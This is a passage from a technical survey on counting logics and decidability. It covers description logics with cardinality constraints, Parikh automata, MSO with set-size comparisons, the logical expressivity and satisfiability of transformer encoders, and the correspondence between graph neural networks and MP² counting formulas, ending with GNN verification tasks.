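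The proof translates the whole problem into BAPA. The type of an element is now the list of all subformulas that are true at it. For each type t, Baader and colleagues introduce a set variable Sₜ for the successors of the elements of type t (or one variable per relation, if there are several relations). All types share the same variables for the colours. The BAPA formula then requires, for each type t, that either no element has type t or Sₜ satisfies the constraints in t.

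Take a type t with the constraints "there are at least four cars", "x likes every car" and "x likes at most three things". They become

|Car| ≥ 4, Car ⊆ Sₜ and |Sₜ| ≤ 3,

which have no solution, so no element can have type t. There are exponentially many types, so the BAPA formula is exponentially long. Satisfiability for quantifier-free BAPA is in NP, which gives the NEXP bound.

To turn a solution into a model, we give every element of type t edges to exactly the elements of Sₜ, so all elements of the same type have the same successors. Some elements may have very many incoming edges and others none, but no formula of the logic can detect this.

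This freedom breaks the encoding of multiplication. Suppose we keep the condition that every node in V has as many edges to U as W has elements, but drop the condition on incoming edges. If V has two nodes and W has three, both a₁ and a₂ can have edges to c₁, c₂ and c₃, and U can have any number of elements from three up. The conditions only force u ≥ w (if V is not empty), so u need not be the product of the sizes of V and W. The reduction needs the condition on incoming edges to ensure that no two nodes in V share a neighbour in U.

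Reversing all the edges would not help. Each node in U would then have exactly one outgoing edge to V, but the mixed condition would have to count the edges arriving at each node in V. Adding a second relation for edges from U back to V would not help either, because no formula can force the two relations to match without counting incoming edges.

Inverse roles let a description logic formula follow a relation backwards and so count incoming edges. Baader and colleagues proved that adding inverse roles to ALCSCC⁺⁺ makes satisfiability undecidable. Bednarczyk and colleagues strengthened this result a year later with a proof that uses only "exactly half" instead of arbitrary linear constraints. The reduction to MP² also works on undirected graphs, because the colours V and U distinguish the two ends of each edge.

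Even with outgoing edges only, mixing local and global counts makes database query answering undecidable. Baader and colleagues proved that no algorithm decides whether an ALCSCC⁺⁺ formula guarantees a positive answer to a given query in every finite model. Such a query can require two edges to end at the same element, which a formula about successors cannot express.

The problem becomes decidable again, and EXP-complete, if the global constraints are separate from the local ones and have the restricted form

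N₁·|C₁| + … + Nₖ·|Cₖ| ≥ M,

where the coefficients are any integers but M must not be negative. This form allows "there are at least five cars" and "at least twice as many cars run on petrol as on diesel", but not "there are at most five cars". The sum of two solutions is always another solution, so, as in the proof for GC², it is enough to find a solution in fractions.

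## 2003 to 2026: counting along a sequence, and transformers

A word such as abaa is also a finite structure. Its elements are the positions 1 to 4, the letters are their colours, and its only relation is the linear order x < y, which holds when x comes before y.

A linear order connects any two different elements, so GP² can use it as a guard to count over the whole structure, just as it can with the relation All. GP² is therefore undecidable on structures with a linear order and one more relation. Words have no second relation, so this argument does not apply to them.

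### Parikh's theorem

A finite automaton reads a word letter by letter, moving between finitely many states, and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. The words it accepts form a regular language. The Parikh image of a word is the vector of its letter counts. For example, the Parikh image of abaa is (3,1), since abaa has three a's and one b.

Rohit Parikh proved in 1966 that the Parikh images of the words in a regular language form a semilinear set. If an accepting run of the automaton returns to a state, the part in between is a loop, and removing it leaves another accepting run. Removing loops for as long as the run still visits every state it originally visited always ends in one of finitely many short runs. The letter counts of the short run are the base vector, and those of the loops are the period vectors. Conversely, adding any of these loops back any number of times gives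 another accepting run, because the short run still passes through a state on each of them.

The Parikh image ignores the order of the letters. The languages {ab, abab, ababab, ...} and {ab, aabb, aaabbb, ...} therefore have the same image, the set of all pairs (n,n) with n ≥ 1. A finite automaton can recognise the first but not the second, because it cannot store an arbitrarily large n. The second is context-free, and Parikh's theorem covers all context-free languages too, as *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes.

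### Comparing sets of positions

Monadic second-order logic (MSO) extends first-order logic with quantifiers over sets of elements. Around 1960 Julius Richard Büchi, Calvin Elgot and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that on finite words MSO defines exactly the regular languages. Satisfiability is decidable because an algorithm can translate each sentence into an automaton and check whether the automaton accepts any word. But MSO cannot express "more a's than b's", because the words with that property do not form a regular language.

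The extension that Klaedtke and Ruess published in 2003 can. Their report *Parikh Automata and Monadic Second-Order Logics with Linear Cardinality Constraints* deals with constraints of the form

|X₁| + … + |Xᵣ| < |Y₁| + … + |Yₛ|.

The full logic is undecidable. It becomes decidable if the constraints involve only sets introduced by existential quantifiers at the front of the formula. For example, the constraint in "there are sets X and Y such that X contains exactly the a's in odd positions, Y contains exactly the b's in even positions, and |Y| < |X|" is allowed.

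Parikh automata decide this fragment. A Parikh automaton is a finite automaton whose transitions carry vectors of natural numbers. It accepts a word if some run ends in an accepting state and the sum of the vectors along the run lies in a given semilinear set. For the example, the automaton alternates between a state for odd positions and one for even positions. It adds (1,0) for an a in an odd position, (0,1) for a b in an even position and (0,0) otherwise, and the sum (m,n) must satisfy n < m. By Parikh's theorem, the possible sums form a semilinear set. Intersecting this set with the condition n < m gives another semilinear set, and an algorithm can check whether that set is empty.

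The logic becomes undecidable when a constraint must hold for every choice of some set or position. Bès (2013), in *Expansions of MSO by cardinality relations*, gives a short proof that uses only the relation |X| = |Y|. Number the positions from 0. Then z = x·y holds for positive x, y and z if there is a set A of positions up to z such that

- A contains 0 and z,
- A has as many elements as there are positions from 0 to x, and
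- for any two consecutive elements a < a′ of A, there are as many positions from a to a′ − 1 as from 0 to y − 1.

For 2·3 = 6, the set A = {0, 3, 6} has three elements, and consecutive elements are three positions apart. The last condition compares a different interval for each pair of consecutive elements, so the sets it compares are not quantified at the front of the formula.

Feferman and Vaught showed in 1959 that MSO without the order remains decidable when the relation |X| = |Y| is added. Bès proved that, with the order, adding any condition on set sizes that MSO cannot already express makes MSO on finite words undecidable. MSO can express "|X| is even" but not "|X| is a power of 2", although C² remains decidable with the latter as a global constraint. On infinite sequences, his proof uses such an inexpressible condition to define equal size. Two finite sets X and Y have the same size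 exactly when, for every finite set Z disjoint from both, X ∪ Z satisfies the condition if and only if Y ∪ Z does. A finite word may have too few positions for a suitable Z, so Bès uses a variant that is correct for sets that are small compared with the word.

### C² with linear orders

C² compares counts only with fixed numbers. *Two-Variable Logic with Counting and a Linear Order* (Charatonik and Witkowski, 2016) shows how adding linear orders affects its finite satisfiability problem. With one linear order and no other binary relation except that order's successor relation, the problem is NEXP-complete, as it is for C² alone. With one order and further binary relations, it is still decidable but vastly harder. With two orders and two further relations, it is undecidable.

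The second case is as hard as reachability for vector addition systems. These are machines with counters that can go up and down but never below zero. Reachability asks whether such a machine can get from one configuration to another. A structure can represent a run as a line of steps, and a free relation can match every increase of a counter with a later decrease of the same counter. If each step has exactly one partner, no counter ever drops below zero and all end at zero. The formula only uses "exactly one", but it compares two unbounded numbers, the increases and decreases so far, at every point of the run. In 2016 the complexity of reachability was unknown. Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, and independently Jérôme Leroux, proved in 2021 that it grows like the Ackermann function, faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

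The proof for two orders shows that C² can define the successor relation s of an order by requiring that s(x,y) implies x < y, that every element except the last has exactly one outgoing s-edge, and that every element except the first has exactly one incoming one. The s-edges then form a chain from the first element to the last. Any element outside this chain would lie on a cycle, which is impossible because s-edges only lead forwards. Two-variable logic with two orders and both their successor relations was already known to be undecidable, so C² with two orders is undecidable too.

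### Attention

A transformer is a layered neural network for sequences, and large language models are transformers. Like a GNN, it keeps a vector for each element, here each position of a word. An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors over the positions, whereas a GNN adds up the vectors of the neighbours. For each position i, the layer computes a score for every position j from their two vectors, and turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. A small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. A mask restricts position i to positions up to i. A positional encoding adds information about i to the initial vector at position i. With neither a mask nor a positional encoding, the order of the letters makes no difference.

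The theory distinguishes several types of attention:

- Softmax attention, the type used in practice, makes the weight of j proportional to e raised to its score, so every weight is positive.
- Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.
- Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to one position with the highest score, for instance the leftmost.
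- Uniform attention gives all positions the same weight. It is a special case of both softmax and average-hard attention.

A transformer encoder accepts a word if a fixed linear function of the final vector at one designated position is positive.

### Counting logics for transformers

Uniform attention can count because it averages each vector entry over all positions. If an entry is 1 at every a and 0 elsewhere, its average is the number of a's divided by the length of the word. Two such fractions have the same denominator, so comparing them compares the counts.

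Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, used the logic FOC[+;MOD]. It has variables for positions and for counts, linear arithmetic on the counts, and tests for a position's remainder modulo a fixed number, but no order between positions. Softmax encoders with arbitrary precision can recognise every language that this logic defines. The logic defines every language that a fixed-precision softmax encoder recognises, if the encoder computes averages exactly before rounding them. These encoders have periodic positional encodings and no mask.

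Whether a word satisfies a sentence of FOC[+;MOD] depends only on how often each letter occurs at positions with each remainder modulo M, where M is a common multiple of the moduli in the sentence. Satisfiability therefore reduces to Presburger arithmetic, as for the one-variable logic P₁, so an algorithm can decide whether such a fixed-precision encoder accepts at least one word. However, the logic is too weak to define the set of words of the form 0ⁿ1ⁿ, because swapping two letters that are M positions apart does not change whether a word satisfies the sentence.

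Other logics can use the order of positions. One is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes positions with operators such as "next" and "until". In *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) proved that average-hard encoders with real numbers and suitable positional encodings recognise every language definable in LTL extended with linear conditions on counts. These languages include "more a's than b's" and "an even number of a's". Unique-hard encoders can recognise neither.

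The counting language C-RASP keeps the counts but drops most of LTL. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, introduced it as a small programming language, together with an equivalent logic. In this logic, #[φ] is the number of positions up to and including the current one at which φ is true. Formulas can compare sums and differences of such counts, and a word belongs to the language if the formula is true at its last position. The following formula defines the correctly nested sequences of brackets:

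#[open] = #[close] ∧ #[ #[close] > #[open] ] = 0.

The first part compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, and requires this count to be zero. For "())(" the totals are equal, but the first three positions contain one opening and two closing brackets, so the formula is false.

Yang and Chiang compile every C-RASP program into a softmax transformer with a mask and no positional encoding. Later work showed that C-RASP defines exactly the same languages as masked softmax transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside the attention computation, where the number may grow logarithmically with the word's length.

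### Does a transformer accept any word?

The satisfiability problem for a transformer is to decide whether it accepts at least one word. Many verification tasks reduce to this problem. For example, to prove that a transformer accepts only words in which every key is followed by a permitted value, one shows that no accepted word breaks the rule.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved satisfiability undecidable for encoders with average-hard attention and exact numbers. Like the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, theirs uses tables, here triangular ones whose rows have one entry, two entries, three entries and so on. A word lists the rows one after another. If an entry is at position k in the word and its row has r entries, the entry below it is at position k + r. The positional encoding supplies k and the sum 0 + 1 + … + k, from which two layers can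 compute the row and column of each entry. The encoder can then use attention to find the entry below and check that the two fit together. The problem remains undecidable if the encoder uses only about log n bits per number for words of length n.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that undecidability already holds for a much simpler architecture, with only two layers of uniform attention, no mask and no positional encoding. The result covers softmax and average-hard attention, with exact rational numbers or logarithmic precision.

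The proof uses averages to multiply. Take a word with two a's, three b's and an end marker, so six positions in all. The first layer gives every position the fraction of a's, 2/6. Each b then keeps this value, while all other positions replace it with 0. The average in the second layer is

(3 · 2/6) / 6 = 6/36,

the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length. To give a single count the same denominator, the encoder multiplies it by the number of end markers, which is 1. The encoder can therefore test a system of quadratic equations in the letter counts, and Hilbert's tenth problem reduces to its satisfiability. With one layer of uniform attention the problem is decidable, while the case of one softmax layer remained open, as *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) notes.

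Softmax encoders also seem able to learn such non-linear counting. The same researchers trained them to recognise the words in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was about 99% on words of up to 500 letters and at least 94% on words of 501 to 1,000 letters.

C-RASP has no such products. If a C-RASP language is closed under reordering letters, its Parikh image is semilinear. But a program can use the order of the letters to enforce a product, as Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, showed. For 2·3 = 6, consider the word

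xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY,

where the spaces are only for readability. It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The program fixes the order of the blocks and adds two conditions:

- at every y, #[z] − #[Z] = #[x];
- at every Y, #[z] = #[Z].

The difference #[z] − #[Z] starts each round at 0. It must reach the number of x's before the y and return to 0 before the Y, so every round contains exactly as many z's as there are x's. There is one round for each y, so the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. To encode a system of equations, a program joins one such word for each equation with separators and requires every unknown to have the same value throughout. Satisfiability for C-RASP is therefore undecidable, even when counts are nested only two deep.

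C-RASP counts only backwards, yet Presburger modal logic, which also counts in only one direction, is decidable. A model of Presburger modal logic can give each node its own successors, whereas in a word that C-RASP runs on, the letters before one position also come before every later position, so conditions at successive positions constrain the same letters.

Because of the match with C-RASP, the problem is also undecidable for two-layer masked softmax transformers with fixed precision outside attention. No computable function of such a transformer's size bounds the length of the shortest word it accepts, so testing every word up to a length computed from its size cannot, in general, prove that it accepts none. Nor is there such a bound for the shortest word on which two of these transformers differ. Yang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can compute how long the training examples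 must be to guarantee correct behaviour on all longer inputs.

### Decidable cases

One remedy is to limit the length of the input. For average-hard encoders, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that satisfiability is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. A small architecture does not help much. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* proves that it is co-NP-complete to certify that no input within an explicit length bound produces a given output, even for two masked attention layers without feed-forward networks and with numbers of about log n bits. (A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short certificate, which here is an input that produces the output.)

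The other remedy is to use a fixed number of bits everywhere, including inside attention, as in quantized GNNs. Sälzer and colleagues proved in 2024 that satisfiability is then in NEXP for softmax or average-hard encoders with no mask and a periodic positional encoding. With so few possible values, attention gives the same results on a very long word as on a suitably shortened one. One can therefore cut pieces out of a long accepted word, keeping the positional encoding aligned, until its length is at most exponential in the size of the encoder. If arbitrary positional encodings are allowed, the problem is still decidable but NEXP-hard.

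If a masked softmax transformer with a fixed number of bits everywhere accepts any word, it also accepts one of at most exponential length. Yang and colleagues showed that these transformers correspond to the fragment of C-RASP without negative coefficients. A program in this fragment can check whether a count reaches a fixed threshold, but it cannot compare two unbounded counts, as the encoding of multiplication requires. The exponential bound cannot be improved in general, because a condition such as #[a] = n takes only about log n digits to write but needs a word with n a's.

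Unique-hard attention cannot compare unbounded counts either, but its satisfiability problem is harder. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. This holds for masked encoders with either rational numbers or fixed precision. For the upper bound, they translate the encoder into an LTL formula of at most exponential length. LTL satisfiability can be decided with memory polynomial in the length of the formula.

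The proof of the lower bound uses unique-hard attention to find the nearest earlier position with given properties. An encoder of size polynomial in N can check that a word lists all N-bit numbers in order, each followed by a symbol, and that neighbouring symbols fit together. The numbers act as addresses for the 2ᴺ cells of a Turing machine's tape, and a longer word can describe a whole run by listing one tape after another. Since such a machine can run for doubly exponentially many steps, the shortest word that the encoder accepts can be doubly exponentially long.

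## 2020 to 2026: graph neural networks as counting formulas

A GNN can count more directly than a transformer because it adds values instead of averaging them, and a sum of zeros and ones is a count. As a result, every network in a large class of GNNs has an equivalent MP² formula, and every MP² formula has an equivalent network in that class.

### One layer, computed by hand

The input of a GNN is a finite directed graph with coloured nodes. At the start, each node's vector has one entry per colour, which is 1 if the node has that colour and 0 if not. In the version of Benedikt and colleagues, each layer then computes a new vector h′(v) for every node v from the old vectors h:

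h′(v) = f( C·h(v) + A_out·S_out(v) + A_in·S_in(v) + R·S_all + b ).

S_out(v) is the sum of the old vectors of v's out-neighbours, the nodes to which v has an edge. S_in(v) is the same sum for the in-neighbours, and S_all, the global readout, is the sum over all nodes of the graph. Each layer has its own weight matrices C, A_out, A_in and R and its own bias vector b. The activation function f acts on each entry separately. After the last layer, the network accepts v if the first entry of its vector is at least 1/2. A network is local if it has no readout, meaning that R = 0 in every layer.

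A common activation function in this theory is truncated ReLU. TrReLU(z) is 0 when z < 0, z when 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, and 1 when z > 1.

Take a graph with five nodes. Node a has no colour, b and c are green, and d and e are red. Edges run from a to b, c and d, from d to a and e, and from e to b. The vectors list green first, so b starts with (1,0) and d with (0,1). Let the network have a single layer with A_out = (1, −2) and all other weights 0. It computes

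TrReLU(green out-neighbours − 2·red out-neighbours).

| Node | S_out | Weighted sum | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2,1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| b | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| d | (0,1) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| e | (1,0) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

The network accepts only e. If we add a readout with R = (−1/2, 0), the layer also subtracts half the number of green nodes in the whole graph. There are two green nodes, so every weighted sum drops by 1 and the network no longer accepts e. Such a layer mixes local and global counts in one sum, as an MP² formula can mix them in one inequality.

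### First-order properties

Early theoretical work on GNNs studied which pairs of nodes they can distinguish. Colour refinement, also known as the Weisfeiler–Leman test, gives an upper limit. In each round, every node gets a new colour that records its old colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. As Schwarzentruber explains, this colour contains everything a local GNN needs to compute the node's next vector. Two nodes with the same colour after t rounds therefore have the same vector after t layers. His example is a pair of molecules, dodecahedrane and decaprismane, each drawn as a graph with 20 nodes of the same colour. Every node in both graphs has three neighbours, so refinement never separates any of them, even though only decaprismane has cycles of length four.

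Such results do not determine which properties a single network can recognise on graphs of every size. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, answered this question for first-order properties on undirected graphs. They proved that a local GNN can express a first-order property exactly when graded modal logic can. The formulas of this logic combine colours with "not", "and" and the quantifier

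∃≥N y (E(x,y) ∧ φ(y)),

which means "at least N neighbours satisfy φ".

The proof first builds a GNN for each formula of graded modal logic. The converse uses Martin Otto's theorem that a first-order property is expressible in graded modal logic if it never distinguishes two nodes that colour refinement cannot separate. A local GNN always gives the same answer at two such nodes, so the theorem applies to every first-order property it computes. This direction holds for any choice of functions in the layers.

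C² can express more, such as "x is red, and some node that is not a neighbour of x has at least two blue neighbours". The second node may be in a part of the graph with no connection to x, where local layers cannot reach it. Barceló and colleagues showed that GNNs with readout can express every C² formula. In their experiments with artificial graphs, local networks had trouble fitting data labelled by C² formulas, while networks with readout also worked on graphs larger than those in training.

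The result for local networks covers only first-order properties, and most GNNs compute properties that are not first-order. Even the small example above is not first-order, as its undirected version shows. Let N be the largest number in the quantifiers of some graded modal formula. Compare a node with 3N green and N red neighbours to a node with N of each, where the neighbours have no other edges. The formula has the same truth value at both nodes because it cannot distinguish counts of N or more, but only the first node has more than twice as many green neighbours as red ones. So no graded modal formula expresses the property, and by the theorem no first-order formula does either.

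### Finitely many values

In 2024 (journal version 2026), Benedikt and colleagues described all the properties, first-order or not, that GNNs with rational weights and eventually constant activation functions can express. An eventually constant function has a fixed value below some left threshold and a fixed value above some right threshold. For truncated ReLU, the thresholds are 0 and 1.

The main step is to show that only finitely many vectors can occur in such a network, although there are infinitely many input graphs. Suppose that the network uses truncated ReLU and that all weights and biases in the first layer are multiples of 1/3. The layer starts from zeros and ones, so each sum inside the activation function is a multiple of 1/3. The sum can be as large as we like, since a node may have any number of neighbours, but truncated ReLU leaves only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the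 weights and biases of the second layer are multiples of 1/2, its sums are multiples of 1/6, which leaves seven possible values. In general, if the sums of a layer are multiples of 1/p, there are at most

p·(right threshold − left threshold) + 1

values for each entry. The readout changes nothing in this argument, because it also adds up multiples of a fixed fraction.

An algorithm can therefore list all candidate vectors layer by layer, though the list may contain vectors that no graph produces. In the five-node example, all weights are integers, so the only possible outputs are 0 and 1.

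The argument fails if weights can be irrational. Benedikt and colleagues consider a layer for graphs with one colour, in which out-neighbours have weight √2 and in-neighbours have weight −1. A node with s coloured out-neighbours and t coloured in-neighbours gets the value TrReLU(s√2 − t). For (s,t) = (1,1), (3,4) and (5,7) this is about 0.414, 0.243 and 0.071. For every s ≥ 1 we can choose t so that s√2 − t lies between 0 and 1. Different values of s then give different results, since otherwise √2 would be rational, so this single layer has infinitely many possible values.

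### From a network to a formula

For each vector on each layer's list, the translation constructs a formula that is true at exactly the nodes with that vector. Before the first layer, the formula specifies only the node's colours, so the formula for the vector (1,0) is Green(x) ∧ ¬Red(x).

For the next layer, we group the neighbours of x by their old vectors. If five out-neighbours have the vector s, they contribute 5·A_out·s to the sum, where A_out·s is fixed. Every entry of the sum is then a linear combination of counts of nodes that satisfy formulas we already have. The bias and the old vector of x contribute constants, with a separate case for each possible old vector. Multiplying by a common denominator turns "the sum equals k/p" into a Presburger quantifier. At the two thresholds, ≤ or ≥ replaces the equals sign. The formula for the whole network is the disjunction over all final vectors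 whose first entry is at least 1/2.

In the example, the weights (1, −2) give 1 for a neighbour that is only green, −2 for one that is only red, −1 for one with both colours and 0 for one with neither. The output is 1 when

#y[E(x,y) ∧ Green(y) ∧ ¬Red(y)] − 2·#y[E(x,y) ∧ Red(y) ∧ ¬Green(y)] − #y[E(x,y) ∧ Green(y) ∧ Red(y)] ≥ 1.

A neighbour with both colours contributes 1 − 2, so the condition simplifies to

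φ(x): #y[E(x,y) ∧ Green(y)] − 2·#y[E(x,y) ∧ Red(y)] ≥ 1.

In the graph with five nodes, φ is true only at e.

Now add a second layer that takes one third of the sum of the out-neighbours' outputs. Its possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The formula for 2/3 is #y[E(x,y) ∧ φ(y)] = 2, and the formula for 1 is #y[E(x,y) ∧ φ(y)] ≥ 3. Both values pass the threshold of 1/2, so the network with two layers is equivalent to

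#y[E(x,y) ∧ φ(y)] ≥ 2.

The formula can be exponentially longer than the description of the network. A layer that multiplies a count by 1/k can output k+1 values, and the translation needs a formula for each of them. For k = 1,000,000 that makes over a million formulas, while the weight takes only about 20 binary digits to write. The denominators also multiply from layer to layer.

Some networks have a shorter translation. If all weights are integers and the activation is truncated ReLU, every vector entry is 0 or 1, so the translation can use a formula for each entry instead of each vector. *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) efficiently translates a broad class of GNNs into a modal logic with linear inequalities between counts. Benedikt and colleagues identify this class as the networks with truncated ReLU and integer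 weights.

### From a formula to a network

The translation in the other direction uses one layer for each subformula. First list the subformulas of an MP² formula so that each one comes after its parts. Every node's vector has an entry for each subformula, as well as entries that keep the original colours. Layer number i sets entry i to 1 at the nodes where subformula i is true and to 0 at all others. It also copies the entries that earlier layers have already computed. If we write φ for the entry of a subformula φ, the rules are:

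- ¬φ becomes TrReLU(1 − φ);
- φ ∧ ψ becomes TrReLU(φ + ψ − 1);
- λ₁·#y[…] + … + λₖ·#y[…] ≥ δ becomes TrReLU(λ₁·S₁ + … + λₖ·Sₖ − δ + 1).

In the last rule, each S is the sum of one entry over the out-neighbours, the in-neighbours or all nodes, depending on what the formula counts. If the weighted sum of the counts is at least δ, the expression in brackets is at least 1 and the output is 1. Otherwise, because counts are whole numbers, the weighted sum is at most δ − 1, so the expression is at most 0 and the output is 0. The other comparisons can be written using ≥. For instance, "= δ" means "≥ δ and not ≥ δ+1".

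For φ, the number δ is 1, so the rule gives

TrReLU(green out-neighbours − 2·red out-neighbours − 1 + 1),

which is the layer we started from. The complete network has one layer for Green(x), one for Red(x), one for the inequality, and a last one that moves the result to the first entry. After the third layer, the entries for these subformulas are (0,0,0) at a, (0,1,0) at d and (0,1,1) at e. If we want only red nodes that satisfy φ, the conjunction needs another layer, which computes TrReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 at e and TrReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 at d.

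This translation takes polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues had already turned graded modal logic formulas into GNNs by using feature-vector entries for subformulas. In their construction, all layers have the same weights and recompute every subformula.

### Which networks match which logic

The two translations together show that, for rational weights and eventually constant activations,

- networks with readout match MP²;
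- local networks match MP² with local counts only;
- networks that ignore in-neighbours match MP² without counts over in-neighbours.

In 2026, Benedikt and colleagues added non-mixing networks, in which each layer uses sums over neighbours or the readout, but not both. The same translation turns them into formulas of the logic GandLP², which allows local and global counts but not in the same inequality. Many networks used in practice have this form, with local layers followed by a readout at the end.

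The choice of activation function does not affect which properties a network can express, as long as the function is eventually constant. One can translate any such network into a formula, and the formula back into a network with truncated ReLU that accepts the same nodes, although its numerical outputs may differ.

No network of this class can recognise whether a node x has an even number of neighbours, an example that *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) uses for properties beyond first-order logic. The matching logic, MP² as defined here, has no congruences, so it offers no direct way to state this property. To see why the networks fail, suppose a node has n uncoloured neighbours that have no other edges. When n is large enough, every sum in the first layer either lies beyond a threshold or does not depend on n. The vectors therefore stop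 changing as n grows, and the same then holds for each later layer, so the network gives the same answer for all large n, even or odd.

### Limiting the counts instead of the sums

*The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2025) limits how many copies of a vector the aggregation function counts, rather than limiting the values that come out of a sum, as eventually constant activations do. A k-bounded aggregation function ignores copies beyond the k-th, so it gives the same result for k neighbours with a certain vector as for any larger number. The entrywise maximum is 1-bounded, for example, because repetitions do not affect a maximum.

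These networks, too, can produce only finitely many vectors. A node's next vector depends on its current vector and, for each possible vector, on how many neighbours have it, a number from 0 to k. If S vectors are possible in one layer, at most S·(k+1)^S are possible in the next local layer. For one colour and k = 1, this bound grows from 2 to 8 to 2,048.

Unlike sums, however, bounded aggregation never leads beyond first-order logic. Cuenca Grau and colleagues found an exact match for six types of network:

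| The network aggregates over | 1-bounded | k-bounded for some k |
|---|---|---|
| neighbours | modal logic K | graded modal logic |
| neighbours and all nodes | K with "some node satisfies φ" | graded modal logic with "at least N nodes satisfy φ" |
| neighbours and non-neighbours | two-variable logic | C² |

Reaching C² required a separate aggregation over non-neighbours, because a bounded readout cannot express properties such as "x has exactly k non-neighbours". A network with ordinary sums can compute this number by subtracting the number of neighbours from the total number of nodes.

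### Readout goes beyond C²

Barceló and colleagues had shown that GNNs with readout can express every C² formula, but left open whether C² contains every first-order property these networks can express. Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proved that it does not. Their example, on directed graphs, is the property that the edges form a strict linear order. First-order logic can define this property, but stating transitivity takes three variables. For every C² formula, they construct a strict linear order and a graph that is not one, which the formula does not distinguish.

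A GNN cannot check transitivity directly either, but it can use a different description of linear orders. A graph is a linear order if every two nodes have an edge between them and no two have the same number of incoming edges. With n nodes, these numbers must be 0, 1, …, n−1. The node with no incoming edges has an edge to every other node. Removing it lowers all the other numbers by one, so the same argument applies to the rest of the graph.

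The network's first layer gives each node with n incoming edges the value 10ⁿ, and the second adds up the values of each node's in-neighbours. In a linear order with four nodes, the last node's in-neighbours have the values 1, 10 and 100, which add up to 111. The readout checks that all nodes have different first-layer values and that the sum at each node with value 10ⁿ is written in decimal as n ones.

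Powers of ten and a readout that compares all pairs of values are far from what practical networks use. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, obtained the same result with only sums and the ordinary ReLU function, max(0, z). They proved that a graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has

n(n−1)/2 edges and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 walks of two edges.

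For three nodes, these numbers are 3 and 1. The order with edges a → b, b → c and a → c has only one two-edge walk, a → b → c. Reversing the edge a → c turns the graph into a cycle with three two-edge walks.

A network can compute all four quantities. Summing 1 over a node's out-neighbours gives its number of outgoing edges, and a readout of these numbers gives the number of edges in the graph. Summing over out-neighbours once more before the readout gives the number of walks. A readout of 1 gives every node the value n, and a second readout sums these values to n². The network can compute n² because ReLU, unlike truncated ReLU, has no upper limit. Six layers are enough for the whole test.

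Funk and Kojelis also found that readout adds much less under either of two restrictions. The first is a fixed bound on the number of edges at a node, which is natural for molecules and road networks. The second is bounded aggregation over neighbours, combined with any readout function. In both cases, the first-order properties that GNNs can express are exactly those of graded modal logic extended with statements of the form "at least N nodes satisfy φ". A GNN can therefore express the linear order only if it combines a readout with unbounded counts of neighbours.

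### Mean, maximum and arbitrary functions

Some GNNs take the mean of the neighbours' vectors instead of their sum. The mean is the same for a node with one green and one red neighbour as for a node with two of each. Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, proved that sum is strictly more expressive than mean, and mean strictly more expressive than maximum, if the functions that combine the results may be arbitrary. This holds with and without readout.

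Local networks with arbitrary functions have the same expressive power as graded modal logic with infinitely long conjunctions and disjunctions but finite nesting of quantifiers. This logic can express "the number of neighbours of x belongs to M" for any set M of natural numbers, even one that no algorithm can compute, by listing the members of M in an infinite disjunction. An algorithm cannot process such formulas in general, whereas each MP² formula is finite and the translation computes it from the network's weights.

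## 2024 to 2026: deciding questions about networks with bounded activations

Once a network has an equivalent formula, a procedure for deciding satisfiability can answer questions about how the network behaves on all input graphs. For networks with eventually constant activations, such as truncated ReLU, whether such a procedure exists depends mainly on the readout and on the precision of the arithmetic.

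### Verification questions

Benedikt and colleagues ask whether a network is satisfiable, meaning it accepts some node of some graph, and whether it is universally satisfiable, meaning it accepts every node of some graph. A network that accepts exactly the nodes with more outgoing than incoming edges is satisfiable, since it accepts a in the graph a → b. But it is not universally satisfiable, because the nodes of a finite graph have as many outgoing edges in total as incoming ones. One can also ask whether two networks are equivalent, meaning they accept the same nodes in every graph.

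More often, a user wants to compare a network with a specification, a formula S(x) about nodes. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three such tasks, using the example of a network that marks power plants as essential.

- Sufficiency: the network accepts every node that satisfies S. For instance, does it mark every plant that serves more than a thousand users?
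- Necessity: every node that the network accepts satisfies S. Does every plant it marks have at least three substations?
- Consistency: the network accepts at least one node that satisfies S. Can it mark a wind farm whose turbines have a total capacity below 12 MW?

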